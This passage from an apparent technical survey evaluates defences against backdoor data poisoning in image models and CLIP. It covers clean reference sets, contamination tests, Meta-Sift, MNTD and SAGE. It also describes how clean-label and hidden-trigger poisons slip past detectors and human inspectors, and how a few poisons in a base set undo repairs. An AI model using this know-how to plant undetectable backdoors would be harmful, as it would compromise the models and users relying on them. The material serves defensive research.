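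The researchers tested each repair method with 2,500, 500 and 100 clean images to see how many it needed. They used one attack on CIFAR-10, with a watermark as the trigger. The undefended model had a clean accuracy of 84.9% and an ASR of almost 100%. Each cell gives the clean accuracy followed by the ASR.

| Clean images | Neural Cleanse | Fine-pruning | NAD | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 78.4% / 6.5% | 81.4% / 99.6% | 46.8% / 7.1% | 82.2% / 7.0% |
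| 500 | 78.2% / 25.7% | 78.1% / 85.7% | 38.5% / 9.1% | 80.1% / 5.2% |
| 100 | 84.1% / 99.9% | 73.0% / 97.8% | 36.1% / 5.8% | 76.9% / 4.0% |

With 100 images, Neural Cleanse left the model almost unchanged. I-BAU still stopped the attack, but accuracy fell by eight points. The comparison covers only one attack and comes from I-BAU's developers. NAD's poor accuracy may be partly due to its settings, since Zeng and colleagues found it very sensitive to how they altered the images during fine-tuning.

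Their mathematical analysis gives little assurance for such small sets. It bounds the error rate on new images with $\delta$ added, and one term of the bound, at 95% confidence, is

$$3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

This term alone is 5 percentage points for 5,000 images and 37 percentage points for 100 images. I-BAU's success with 100 images is therefore an experimental result that the theory does not guarantee.

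A labelled clean set also provides extra training data. On GTSRB, I-BAU raised clean accuracy from 97.7% to 99.4% on a model with a BadNets backdoor, and fine-pruning raised it to 99.3%. Zeng and colleagues attribute such gains to the 5,000 additional clean images.

### Training a classifier to judge whole models

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, use a clean set to create examples for a classifier called MNTD, which decides whether a model has a backdoor. They train 4,096 models, known as shadow models. Half are clean models trained on the set, each from a different random starting point, and the other half are trained on copies of the set poisoned with random triggers, target classes and poison rates.

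MNTD feeds ten inputs to each shadow model, joins the outputs into one list of numbers, and trains a classifier to predict from the list whether the model has a backdoor. The inputs start as random noise, and training adjusts them along with the classifier to make backdoored and clean models easier to distinguish. To test a new model, the defender feeds it the same ten inputs and applies the classifier to its outputs, which doesn't require access to the model's parameters.

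The clean set was 2% of the original training data, or 1,000 images for CIFAR-10. The target models were trained on a separate half of the data. Overlap between the clean set and the models' training data would probably make a test easier than a real case, because a defender who gets a model from someone else rarely has the images it was trained on.

The shadow models don't have to be accurate. On CIFAR-10, the clean shadow models were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the target models, but MNTD's AUROC was still 0.92 for patch triggers and 0.95 for blended ones. The images don't have to come from the same dataset either. When images of similar classes from Tiny ImageNet replaced the CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC was 0.83 for patch triggers and 0.94 for blended ones.

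The set must be labelled and cover every class, because the shadow models must learn the same task as the target model. The defender also needs deliberately poisoned shadow models. A version of MNTD trained only on clean models had an AUROC of 0.64 for patches on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance in some other tests.

### Requirements side by side

The table compares what each method needs. The sizes are those used in experiments, which may be larger than the minimum.

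| Method | Correct labels? | Every class? | Separate from the training data? | Usual size | What fails without enough suitable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | Yes | Yes | Yes, or an image could rebuild itself | 30 per class | Rebuilding and the threshold become unreliable; a class with no references cannot be checked |
| Confusion Training | No | Yes, ideally | Not strictly | 2,000 for CIFAR-10 | Clean training images stay easy to fit and cause false alarms |
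| Neural Cleanse | Only for the repair | Preferably | No | The full training set originally; 2,500–5,000 in later tests | The target class may no longer stand out |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, to protect each class's accuracy | No | Often 5% of the training data | Accuracy falls, and the backdoor may survive |
| I-BAU | Yes | Yes, to protect each class's accuracy | No | 5,000; tested down to 100 | Accuracy falls |
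| MNTD | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a realistic test | 2% of the training data | The shadow models do not learn the task |

### Methods that need no clean set

Some detectors look for poisons using only the suspect data and a model trained on it. Xu and colleagues list Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering among the detectors that need no clean data. Both assume that the model's internal features differ between poisoned and clean images of the same class.

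Spectral Signatures centres the features of each class on their mean, finds the direction in which they vary most, and removes the images that lie furthest out along it. The number to remove depends on an upper limit on the number of poisons, which the defender must supply. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proved a condition under which the method can separate the two groups. Let poisons make up a share $\varepsilon$ of a class, with $\varepsilon < 1/2$. Let $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ and $\mu_{\text{poison}}$ be the mean features of the two groups, and let $\sigma$ be the largest standard deviation of either group in any direction. It is enough that

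$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}}\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The condition requires the means to be at least 7.7 standard deviations apart if 10% of the class is poisoned, and 24.5 if only 1% is. The method may still work at smaller distances, but the formula shows why rare poisons are harder to find. The condition also excludes classes in which most images are poisoned, such as the target class of a dirty-label attack on 5% of CIFAR-100.

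An attacker can also choose poisons that do not stand out. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested Spectral Signatures on an attack whose poisons have correct labels and no visible trigger. The detector searched 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and flagged 135. For most pairs of classes it caught no poisons, even though the evaluators had specified which class to search. Choosing 135 images at random would catch about 17. The poisons probably looked more typical of the class than many of the clean images did.

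Activation Clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), depends on the poisoned samples in a class forming their own group. Qi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against eleven attacks, and in six of them it caught no poisoned samples. They had deliberately kept the poison rates low, and they note that how well poisoned samples separate from clean ones also varies with the dataset and the network.

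*FLARE* (2024) points out that several methods for cleaning datasets also assume that a model learns the trigger more easily than the ordinary features of a class. To avoid this assumption, FLARE combines unusual activations from every hidden layer and looks for a subspace in which the whole dataset splits into two clusters. The paper reports good results against 22 attacks, but the method still depends on the poisons forming their own cluster.

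In *SCR*'s comparison on CIFAR-10, FLARE caught at least 97% of poisons in four of twelve attacks, 88% in another, and 7% or less in the remaining seven. Against SSBA, which uses a different faint trigger for each image, FLARE flagged half of the clean images and less than 1% of the poisons, so it had evidently split the dataset by something other than whether images were poisoned.

A defender can count the available clean images before choosing a method, but cannot check beforehand whether the poisons form a cluster. If the method flagged half the dataset, the defender would know that something had gone wrong, but other failures are harder to notice. With 500 BadNets poisons among 50,000 images, FLARE flagged on average about 35 poisons and 99 clean images. A defender who inspected these would find real poisons and might conclude that the method had worked, although about 465 poisons were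 still in the training data.

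## Choosing the clean base set and testing how much depends on it

A defender can rarely be certain that a base set is clean, but most papers test their defences only with clean sets. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng and colleagues added a few bad images to the base sets of five defences to see how much the results changed.

### Poisons in the base set

| Defence and measure | Size of base set | Bad images let in | Result with a clean set | Result with the bad images | Result of guessing or no defence |
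|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, TPR | 100 | 1 (1%) | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD, AUROC | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 0.999 | 0.628 | 0.5 |
| Neural Cleanse, ASR | 1,000 | 30 (3%) | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% |
| I-BAU, ASR | 1,000 | 8 (0.8%) | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net, clean accuracy | 100 | 20 (20%) | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% |

The frequency detector checks an image's mix of smooth areas and fine detail for traces of a trigger. When one of its 100 "clean" examples was a BadNets image, it caught far fewer poisoned images than random guessing would, probably because it learned the trigger as a feature of clean images.

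Eight poisoned images in a base set of 1,000 undid most of I-BAU's repair. Neural Cleanse was somewhat less affected by 30. Zeng and colleagues think I-BAU is more sensitive because it adds its simulated trigger to fewer of the base images, so poisons that carry the real trigger and the attacker's label can more easily outweigh those images.

*META-SIFT* summarises its results as a collapse in performance with less than 1% contamination, but only the I-BAU test used so little. MW-Net, which learns how much weight to give each training image when many labels are wrong, had 20% of its base set mislabelled. It lost nine points of accuracy but still did much better than no defence. *META-SIFT* also tested each defence at only one level of contamination, so the table doesn't show whether performance falls gradually or suddenly.

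In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested their own defence with varying numbers of poisoned images added to the clean base set. GARD repairs CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It alters clean images to change the model's internal representation of them as much as possible, then trains the model to undo the change. The base set had 20,000 images, 20 for each of 1,000 classes. The poisoned images carried the trigger and the target class's label.

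| Poisons added | Poisoned share of the target class | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 61.0% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 60.7% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 9% | 60.1% | 68.7% |
| 5 | 20% | 60.6% | 83.1% |
| 10 | 33% | 60.5% | 87.3% |
| 20 | 50% | 60.6% | 98.8% |
| 100 | 83% | 60.8% | 99.95% |

A single poisoned image made up 0.005% of the base set but nearly 5% of the target class, which had only 20 clean images. A low poison rate across the whole set can therefore make contamination look harmless. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.9 points, so a defender who could measure only clean accuracy would not have noticed that the repair had failed.

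### Random draws and human inspection

A defender with no trusted source has to take the base set from the suspect data. If the poison rate is $\pi$, the probability that $n$ randomly drawn images are all clean is about

$$(1-\pi)^n.$$

If 1% of the images are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of being entirely clean. A sample of 1,000 would contain ten poisons on average and has a 0.004% chance of being clean. For a 95% chance of drawing 1,000 clean images, the poison rate would have to be below about 0.005%, or two or three poisons in a dataset of 50,000.

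Checking every image by hand seems safer, and Zeng and colleagues tested this with 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies. They made 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and used a different attack to poison 100 images in each. Three people inspected each dataset, and nobody inspected more than one. The inspectors saw every image with its label and decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

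| What the attack changes | Number of attacks | Poisons missed | Poisons per 1,000 accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1 | 8.3% | 10 |
| Images and labels | 10 | 10.8% | 13 |
| Images only | 5 | over 86% | at least 95 |

The last column follows from the other results. If inspectors miss a share $m$ of the poisons and reject a share $f$ of the clean images, the contamination of the images they accept is

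$$\frac{m\pi}{m\pi + (1-f)(1-\pi)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is 10%, and $f$ averaged 9.13% across all the datasets. After an attack that changes both images and labels, a base set of 1,000 accepted images would contain about 13 poisons, more than the eight that made I-BAU fail. A set of 100 would have a 27% chance of containing no poisons.

Inspection helps more when poisons are rare and mislabelled. At a poison rate of 1%, there are ten poisons per 1,000 images before inspection. The same inspectors would leave about 1.2 of them after an attack that changes both the image and its label, but about 9.5 after a clean-label attack. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so people may spot more triggers in larger photographs. Using two inspectors and keeping only images that both accept would reduce the misses, but probably by less than if their misses were independent, because a trigger that one person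 cannot see is often invisible to another.

*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) argues that a defence should not need a clean reference set, partly because checking images by hand takes effort.

### How Meta-Sift selects clean images

Software can also choose the images, but it needs a good criterion. Zeng and colleagues tested five existing methods that rank images by how unusual they look, and kept the most ordinary images in each class. Several methods did worse than random selection in some tests. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, every image that one method chose from the target class for the base set was poisoned.

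Their own method, Meta-Sift, relies on a difference between clean and poisoned data. A model trained only on clean images should do badly on poisoned ones, since it has never learned to connect a frog with a chequered square to the label "bird". Meta-Sift therefore looks for a way to split the dataset so that a model trained on one part has a high loss on the other. It gives each labelled image $z_i$ a weight $v_i$ between 0 and 1 and seeks

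$$\max_v \sum_i (1-v_i)\,L(\theta^*(v), z_i), \qquad \theta^*(v) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i v_i\,L(\theta, z_i).$$

The second expression trains a model with parameters $\theta$, mainly on images with high weights. The first measures that model's loss $L$, mainly on images with low weights. Solving this exactly would mean training a new model for every possible set of weights, so Meta-Sift uses an approximation:

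1. Train a classifier for one pass over the whole dataset, with equal weights.
2. Make a second pass in which a small network turns each image's loss into a weight. For each batch, update the classifier provisionally, adjust the small network to increase the loss on low-weight images, then update the classifier with the new weights.
3. Repeat this with five random seeds. Each resulting pair of networks scores a randomly cropped, rotated, flipped or blurred copy of every image.
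4. Average the five scores and take the highest-scoring images from each class.

In every main test on CIFAR-10, GTSRB, a face dataset and three subsets of ImageNet, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images with no poisoned images among them. On CIFAR-10, it also succeeded when poisoned images made up 40% of the target class. It took about 500 seconds on CIFAR-10, whereas three of the rival methods first had to train a full model, which alone took 5,411 seconds.

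Meta-Sift assumes that poisoned images are a minority in each class. When they made up half of the target class in a BadNets attack, about 27% of the images it chose from that class were poisoned. Even a low overall poison rate can leave the target class mostly poisoned, as in the dirty-label attacks that poisoned 5% of CIFAR-100.

Meta-Sift also becomes less reliable as the requested set grows. Zeng and colleagues put the safe limit at roughly 5% of the dataset across their attacks. In one BadNets test on CIFAR-10, the largest completely clean selection was 1,550 images with one pair of networks, 5,170 with five pairs and 5,330 with ten. When the networks scored the original images instead of altered copies, the largest clean selection was 280.

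The researchers then tried to fool Meta-Sift by slightly altering the poisons to make them look clean to a trained classifier or to an earlier run of Meta-Sift. Meta-Sift still chose no poisons. But the changes also reduced the ASR of the Narcissus attack from 100% to less than 10%, so the test shows little about whether an attacker could fool the method and keep that backdoor working. The BadNets results are more convincing, because the altered attack still had an ASR of about 90%.

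The next table shows how four defences did against BadNets with three kinds of base set. The random sets came from the poisoned data.

| Defence and measure | Known clean set | Random set | Meta-Sift's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, TPR | 89.27% | 44.88% | 88.54% |
| MNTD, AUROC | 0.992 | 0.473 | 0.995 |
| Neural Cleanse, ASR | 18.83% | 62.67% | 16.42% |
| I-BAU, ASR | 12.58% | 96.55% | 10.65% |

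Meta-Sift's selections worked about as well as known clean images. They gave slightly better results with Neural Cleanse and I-BAU, and Zeng and colleagues suggest this is because Meta-Sift tends to select images that survive cropping and blurring, which may help these defences reconstruct the trigger. Differences of two points could also come from which images were drawn. The frequency detector's TPR with a clean set was 99.95% in the contamination test but 89.27% here, even though both tests used BadNets and 100 CIFAR-10 images.

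### Later ways of filtering the data

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CGD, which uses CLIP to filter a poisoned dataset. CGD treats an image as suspicious if CLIP gives its label a low probability, as with a frog labelled "bird", or if the suspect model fits it unusually well after five training passes, as often happens in clean-label attacks. It keeps an image only if it is outside the most suspicious 20% on each measure.

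Xu and colleagues gave several repair methods either these filtered images or a known clean set of 5% of the training data. One method, Mode Connectivity Repair, moves a model's parameters along a path towards a clean model. Its average ASR against two classic attacks on CIFAR-10, BadNets and Blended, was 51.1% with the clean set and 1.4% with the filtered images. For I-BAU, the ASR rose from 16.5% with the clean set to 25.7% with the filtered images. But the filtered set contained about 70% of the training data, some 14 times as much as the clean set, so these figures mix the effects of size and purity. In a fairer comparison, the researchers filtered only 10% of the poisoned data and found that, for some defences, this worked about as well as 5% clean data.

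CGD depends on CLIP recognising the classes. On photographs of house numbers, CLIP's accuracy was only 13.4%, and the BPP attack still had an ASR of 100% after CGD's own repair.

Even with 1,000 clean images, a detector can miss most poisons when the defender reuses someone else's image encoder and trains only the last layers. In *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), Confusion Training caught none of the poisons in either of two attacks, and ASSET, a related detector, caught 32% and 23%. Retraining only a few layers did not make the model forget ordinary images well enough for the poisons to stand out.

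Zhang and colleagues instead start with a few images from each class. They choose images that, at several layers of the model, stay in their class's largest cluster and have neighbours from the same class. They then train the model to forget these images while learning the rest, and add the images on which it does worst to the set, since these probably resemble the clean images it started with. Like Meta-Sift, this method needs clean images to outnumber poisons in each class.

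### Where the clean images come from

Even perfectly clean base sets can give different results if they come from different sources. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, tested seven repair methods against seven attacks that poisoned 10% of the data. They trained the models on 95% of each dataset and kept the other 5% aside. Every base set was the same size, 5% of the original training data, and came from one of these sources:

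- images the model had trained on, chosen with full knowledge of which were clean
- the 5% held out from training
- synthetic images from generative models
- images with altered brightness
- for CIFAR-10, external images of the same classes from ImageNet.

Wei and colleagues ran each experiment five times. Images from the training data preserved clean accuracy best for every defence but did not always remove the backdoor. For example, fine-tuning on them worked poorly against the Blended attack, while unfamiliar images helped. They suggest that unfamiliar images push the model's parameters further from their backdoored values.

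The table shows the clean accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor after repair. NPD adds a layer that filters the model's features, and FT-SAM is a variant of fine-tuning.

| Defence | Held-out images | Synthetic images | External images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 89.0% | 88.4% | 82.7% |
| NPD | 87.9% | 87.3% | 84.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 88.7% | 86.2% | 76.4% |
| FT-SAM | 90.2% | 87.8% | 79.7% |
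| FST | 86.5% | 85.0% | 77.6% |
| SAU | 86.8% | 88.5% | 79.9% |

The ASR was below 3.3% in every case, so the effect of the source showed mainly in accuracy. Replacing held-out images with external ones lowered accuracy by between 3.5 and 12.3 points. The ranking also changed, as FT-SAM was the most accurate with held-out images, SAU with synthetic images and NPD with external ones.

Accuracy can fall much further on a harder task. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM with synthetic images left a BadNets model with an accuracy of only 15%. Wei and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by slightly altering each base image so that the backdoored model would recognise it more easily. This raised the accuracy on Tiny ImageNet to 40%. With external images on CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning from 76.4% to 85.1%. The ASR sometimes rose slightly too, perhaps because fine-tuning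 on the altered images changed the backdoored model less.

These results also affect how to interpret tests of filtering methods such as Meta-Sift and CGD, which choose images that the suspect model has usually trained on. If an evaluator compares the chosen images with held-out ones, a difference in ASR or accuracy may come from that earlier training as well as from any poisons the filter missed.

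### A stress test for the base set

An evaluator needs separate images for the base set, for tuning and for the final test. With CIFAR-10, they could set aside 5,000 training images before planting the attack, using half for base sets and half for choosing thresholds and other settings. They would then poison some of the remaining 45,000 and use the 10,000 test images only for the final scores.

Some studies take the base set from the test data, which is safe only if they exclude those images when measuring accuracy. Suppose 2,500 of the 10,000 test images are in the base set and the repaired model classifies all of them correctly. If its accuracy on the other 7,500 is 90%, its accuracy on the full test set will be 92.5%. Similarly, if a detector's base set comes from the suspect training data, those images should not count towards the TPR or FPR, because the defender has already told the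 detector that they are clean.

The evaluator can then start from a standard base set, such as 1,000 held-out images with 100 per class, and change one property at a time.

**Size.** A defence can be tested with, for example, 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 clean images. Each larger set should contain the smaller one, so that the curve shows the effect of adding images, and the whole series should be repeated with different random draws. The number needed depends heavily on the method. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) corrects the model's internal representation of triggered inputs. It uses clean images only to estimate an average representation, and about ten were enough for most attacks. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) uses clean examples to choose between candidate models, and still found models with a low ASR on a sentiment task when the number of examples fell from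 50 to 20 per class.

**Class balance.** The test should compare a base set with equal numbers of images per class, one with unequal numbers, and one with no images from the target class. When Wang and colleagues removed all 20 target-class images from GARD's base set, the ASR fell from 0.82% to 0.03% and overall accuracy fell by one point. With 1,000 classes, overall accuracy can't show whether the model still recognises the target class, "mushroom", so the test should also measure accuracy on the missing class.

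**Source.** Compare held-out, training, synthetic and external images in sets of equal size and with the same class balance.

Evaluators should test the effect of contamination by replacing 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 of the clean images with poisons that keep the attacker's labels. Replacing images, rather than adding them, keeps the size of the set constant. A clean-label attack is worth including because human inspectors are most likely to miss its poisons. The results should give the number of poisons, their share of the whole set and their share of the target class. Repeating part of the test with a larger base set would help show whether the number or the share matters more.

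Testing every combination of four sizes, three class balances, four sources and six contamination levels would take 288 settings. Changing one property at a time takes only 14, including the standard set. With five random draws per setting, that makes 70 runs for each pair of attack and defence. This approach can miss interactions, such as a small set being especially sensitive to poisoned images, so the evaluator may want to add a few combinations that a real defender is likely to face. Every defence that can use a given base set should receive the same images, since otherwise a lucky draw could decide the comparison.

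The contamination curve is useful even to a defender who doesn't know how many poisons are in the base set. Suppose a method of collecting images lets through poisons independently, at an average rate of one per 20,000 images. A set of 20,000 would have a 37% chance of containing no poisons, 37% of containing one, 18% of containing two and 8% of containing more. Weighting the results of GARD's test by these probabilities gives an average ASR of about 26%, compared with 0.8% for a perfectly clean set, assuming the poisons act like those in the test. A defence whose ASR was 5% with a clean set and stayed at 5% with two or three poisons would be a better choice for this defender, although it would rank lower in a conventional comparison.

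The published curves should show clean accuracy and ASR for a repair method, or TPR and FPR for a detector, at every setting and with the spread across draws. The index numbers of the images in each base set should be published too. Zeng and colleagues' released code saves these numbers for every set that Meta-Sift selects, so other researchers can test a new defence on the same images.

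## Comparing methods that were given different information

Giving every defence the same clean images makes a comparison fair only if no defence receives anything else. Many also receive information such as the target class, the number of poisons or a few confirmed poisons. When two methods differ in both their algorithm and their information, a better score may come from either.

In the extreme case, a defender can detect triggered inputs using labels alone. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a defender who has as many labelled examples of inputs with and without the trigger as the attacker used, drawn from the same source. This defender can repeat the attacker's training on those labels and use the resulting model as a detector, because an input that activates its backdoor probably contains the trigger. If the attacker's method normally produces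 a backdoor that misses 2% of triggered inputs and activates on 1% of others, the detector will have about the same error rates. An attacker can't avoid this by choosing a trigger rule that is too hard to learn, since the victim's model couldn't learn it either. The proof covers attacks in which the trigger rule enters training only through the labels, as in dirty-label attacks, but it does not cover a defender with only two examples.

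### Kinds of side information

| Information | Where a defender might get it | How it can raise a score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean examples | A trusted source or careful inspection | They show what ordinary images look like and help to set the threshold |
| Verified poisons | Inspection, or an investigation after an attack | They show what to look for, and often which class is the target |
| Target class | Seldom available | The method can ignore all other classes |
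| Number of poisons | Seldom available | The method can flag the right number of images |
| Outside data or a pretrained model | Public datasets | The features do not depend on the poisoned data |
| Type of attack | Experience or a guess | The defender can choose a suitable detector |
| Labels for tuning | Usually only the evaluator has them | The settings suit the test |

The last two are easy to overlook, and the clearest evidence about them comes from anomaly detection, the search for rare, unusual items in a dataset. *ADBench* (2022) compares 30 anomaly detectors on 57 datasets. In one experiment, every anomaly was unusual only in relation to its near neighbours. LOF, which is designed for such anomalies and uses no labels, outperformed every other method, even those given labels for half of the anomalies. Knowing the type of anomaly was therefore more useful than thousands of labels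 might have been to a less suitable detector.

Tuning can also give a method extra information. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) points out that choosing a detector and its settings is difficult without labels, so a method tuned with labels has used them, even if its algorithm doesn't take them as input. In *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026) note that most earlier papers on video anomaly detection trained a model for many epochs and reported the epoch with the best test-set result. In their own comparison, which scored every model after its last epoch, one of the oldest methods came first.

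### SAGE and its two verified poisons

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who has a few verified poisons. The detector, also called SAGE, receives 22 verified images from a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons. It also uses a feature extractor that the researchers trained on CIFAR-100 to give images of the same class similar features.

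SAGE compares each remaining training image with the 22 verified ones. Let $\text{sim}(i,j)$ be the cosine similarity between the features of training image $i$ and verified image $j$, and let $g_j$ be 1 if image $j$ is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The score of image $i$ is

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)}}.$$

This is a weighted average of the $g_j$ in which similar images count for more. The constant $\tau$, which the researchers fix in advance, controls how much more. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5.

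SAGE requires a verified poison, which most other detectors do not. Without one, every $g_j$ is 0, so every score is 0 and SAGE flags nothing.

The formula also links the number of verified poisons to the threshold. Suppose an image has similarity $s_p$ to each of the two poisons and $s_c$ to each of the 20 clean images. SAGE flags it if $2e^{\tau s_p} \ge 20e^{\tau s_c}$, or

$$s_p - s_c \ge \frac{\ln 10}{\tau}.$$

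With five poisons, the right-hand side is $\ln 4/\tau$, 40% smaller. Extra poisons therefore make SAGE more likely to flag any image, in addition to giving it more examples to match.

### How SAGE performed

Han and colleagues first tested three attacks that need no trigger, so they are not backdoors in the usual sense. The attacker subtly alters correctly labelled training images so that the model misclassifies one particular test image. The ASR is the percentage of 20 trials in which this happens, so each trial counts for five percentage points.

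On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, SAGE reduced the ASR to 0% for Feature Collision and Bullseye Polytope. Without a defence, their ASRs were 15–35% and 95–100% respectively, depending on how strongly the attacker altered the images. For the third attack, Gradient Matching, the ASR fell from 75–100% to 0–5%. Clean accuracy fell from about 94.6% to 92.6–94.3% for the first two attacks, and from 94.9% to about 90% for Gradient Matching.

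The paper also reports how many images each of four methods removed. The next table converts these counts into rates for Gradient Matching at the middle of three strengths. Deep k-NN flags images whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours, and EPIC drops images whose effect on training differs from that of the others. Meta-Sift normally selects clean images, but here the researchers used it to delete the 1,000 images it ranked lowest.

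| Method | Images removed | Poisons among them | TPR | FPR | Precision | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 96.1% | 0.84% | 53.6% | 5% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 7.8% | 0.38% | 17.3% | 10% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 10.1% | 1.92% | 5.1% | 40% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 11.9% | 40.6% | 0.3% | 5% |

Han and colleagues report "false positives" of 35.4–50.8% for SAGE across the nine CIFAR-10 settings, but this is the share of removed images that were clean. The actual false positive rate, which is the share of clean images that were removed, was between 0.6% and 1.0%.

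SAGE and EPIC had the same ASR here, but EPIC deleted more than 20 times as many images. The Deep k-NN result is harder to explain, because the method left 461 of the 500 poisons in the data and the ASR still fell from 95% to 10%. Accuracy also fell by almost five points, although the method deleted less than 0.5% of the images. Perhaps the defended models were trained with different settings from the undefended one. If so, some of SAGE's reduction in ASR may also have come from the settings. Retraining on the unfiltered data with the defended models' settings would show how much.

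On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE removed 187 images, including 126 of 250 poisons. That is a TPR of 50%, an FPR of 0.06% and a precision of 67%. The Bullseye Polytope attack then succeeded in two of 20 trials, compared with six without a defence.

The researchers also tested four clean-label backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, each of which poisoned 500 images, or 10% of the target class. Narcissus computes a trigger that strongly suggests the target class, and the three "Wicked" attacks choose which images to poison. SPECTRE is a later method related to Spectral Signatures that rescales the features of each class before looking for outliers. Each cell gives the ASR followed by the clean accuracy.

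| Method | Narcissus | Wicked-BadNets | Wicked-Blended | Wicked-SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.2% / 95.2% | 89.7% / 94.7% | 93.8% / 94.7% | 93.7% / 94.5% |
| SAGE | 13.1% / 92.8% | 27.2% / 94.9% | 46.2% / 94.7% | 34.0% / 94.0% |
| Activation Clustering | 4.3% / 90.2% | 89.2% / 94.7% | 93.8% / 94.5% | 93.8% / 94.1% |
| SPECTRE | 12.4% / 90.5% | 89.6% / 94.3% | 56.1% / 94.3% | 76.1% / 94.0% |
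| Confusion Training | 9.9% / 91.5% | 80.7% / 94.8% | 56.8% / 94.1% | 76.1% / 94.5% |
| FLARE | 4.5% / 53.6% | 7.0% / 55.1% | 10.2% / 45.9% | 7.2% / 49.4% |

SAGE was clearly better than Activation Clustering, SPECTRE and Confusion Training against the Wicked attacks, but between 27% and 46% of attacks still succeeded. Against Narcissus, all three had a lower ASR than SAGE but also somewhat lower accuracy. FLARE nearly always had the lowest ASR but left the model unusable.

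The paper gives no removal counts for the backdoor attacks, so readers can't calculate SAGE's TPR or FPR on them. SAGE may have missed many poisons, or the attacks may need only a few to succeed. The counts would also show how much data FLARE deleted.

### What two poisons are worth

The results support the claim that a few verified poisons can be very useful. In the triggerless tests on CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 96% of the poisons on average while deleting no more than 2% of the data. None of the three baselines with published counts came close on both measures. EPIC found 481 Bullseye Polytope poisons in one setting, but it deleted more than 9,000 images.

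The results can't show that SAGE uses verified poisons better than another method would, because no other method received any. Han and colleagues argue that a classifier fitted to a few dozen images would overfit, which is plausible, but they didn't test one. Some simple rules also need no fitting, such as flagging every image that is closer to a verified poison than to any verified clean image. They didn't run this rule or any other baseline on SAGE's features, which come from a separate labelled dataset.

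Verified poisons also reveal the target class in these attacks, because every poison carries that class's label. SAGE does not use this information, since its score does not depend on the label of the image being examined. A defender with the same two poisons could delete the whole class, which would give a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 9.1% on CIFAR-10. SAGE's triggerless results are much better than that. But it may still not make full use of the information it receives, because searching only the target class would remove every false positive in the other nine classes.

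The paper includes a test of how many verified poisons SAGE needs. With the same number of clean images from every class, two poisons were enough to find most of the rest in each triggerless attack at its weakest setting. With clean images drawn at random, SAGE needed about five. False alarms rose even more, from about 180–220 with balanced classes to 1,500–2,200 with random draws. A random draw of 20 images misses one or two of the ten classes on average, so SAGE has no clean example to match with images from those classes.

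The figures for balanced classes do not match the paper's own removal counts, which imply between 347 and 506 false alarms for the same three attacks. The gap between balanced and random sets is large either way.

### Whether a defender would have verified poisons

Han and colleagues argue that defenders can realistically obtain verified poisons, because an inspection thorough enough to certify images as clean will also find some poisons, as will forensic work after an attack. Existing defences discard these poisons. Kaneko similarly expects examples of triggered inputs to come from investigations and from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

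A set of 22 verified images can take far more than 22 inspections to assemble. If 1% of the data is poisoned and the defender inspects images at random, finding two poisons takes 200 inspections on average, even if the inspector makes no mistakes. A 95% chance of finding at least two takes about 475. The human inspectors in the study by Zeng and colleagues missed more than 86% of poisons with altered images and correct labels. At that miss rate, finding two poisons would take more than 1,400 inspections on average.

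A defender who finds two poisons in 200 inspections also has 198 images judged clean. A fair comparison should therefore give rival methods all 198, not just the 20 that SAGE uses. Some of these images may be poisons that the inspector missed. If an inspector missed 86% of the poisons and rejected no clean images, there would be about a 17% chance that at least one of SAGE's two "clean" images from the target class was poisoned. Han and colleagues expect slower inspection by experts to be more reliable, but they leave tests with poisons in the clean set to future work.

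### The target class and poison count in SCR's comparison

The comparison in *SCR* is more even, but the defences still received three different levels of information. SCR and six of the eight other defences received 30 clean images per class. FLARE received none. SPECTRE also received no clean images, but it did receive the target class and the exact number of poisoned samples.

A method that flags exactly as many images as there are poisons raises one false alarm for every poison that it misses. If $\pi$ is the poison rate, this means that

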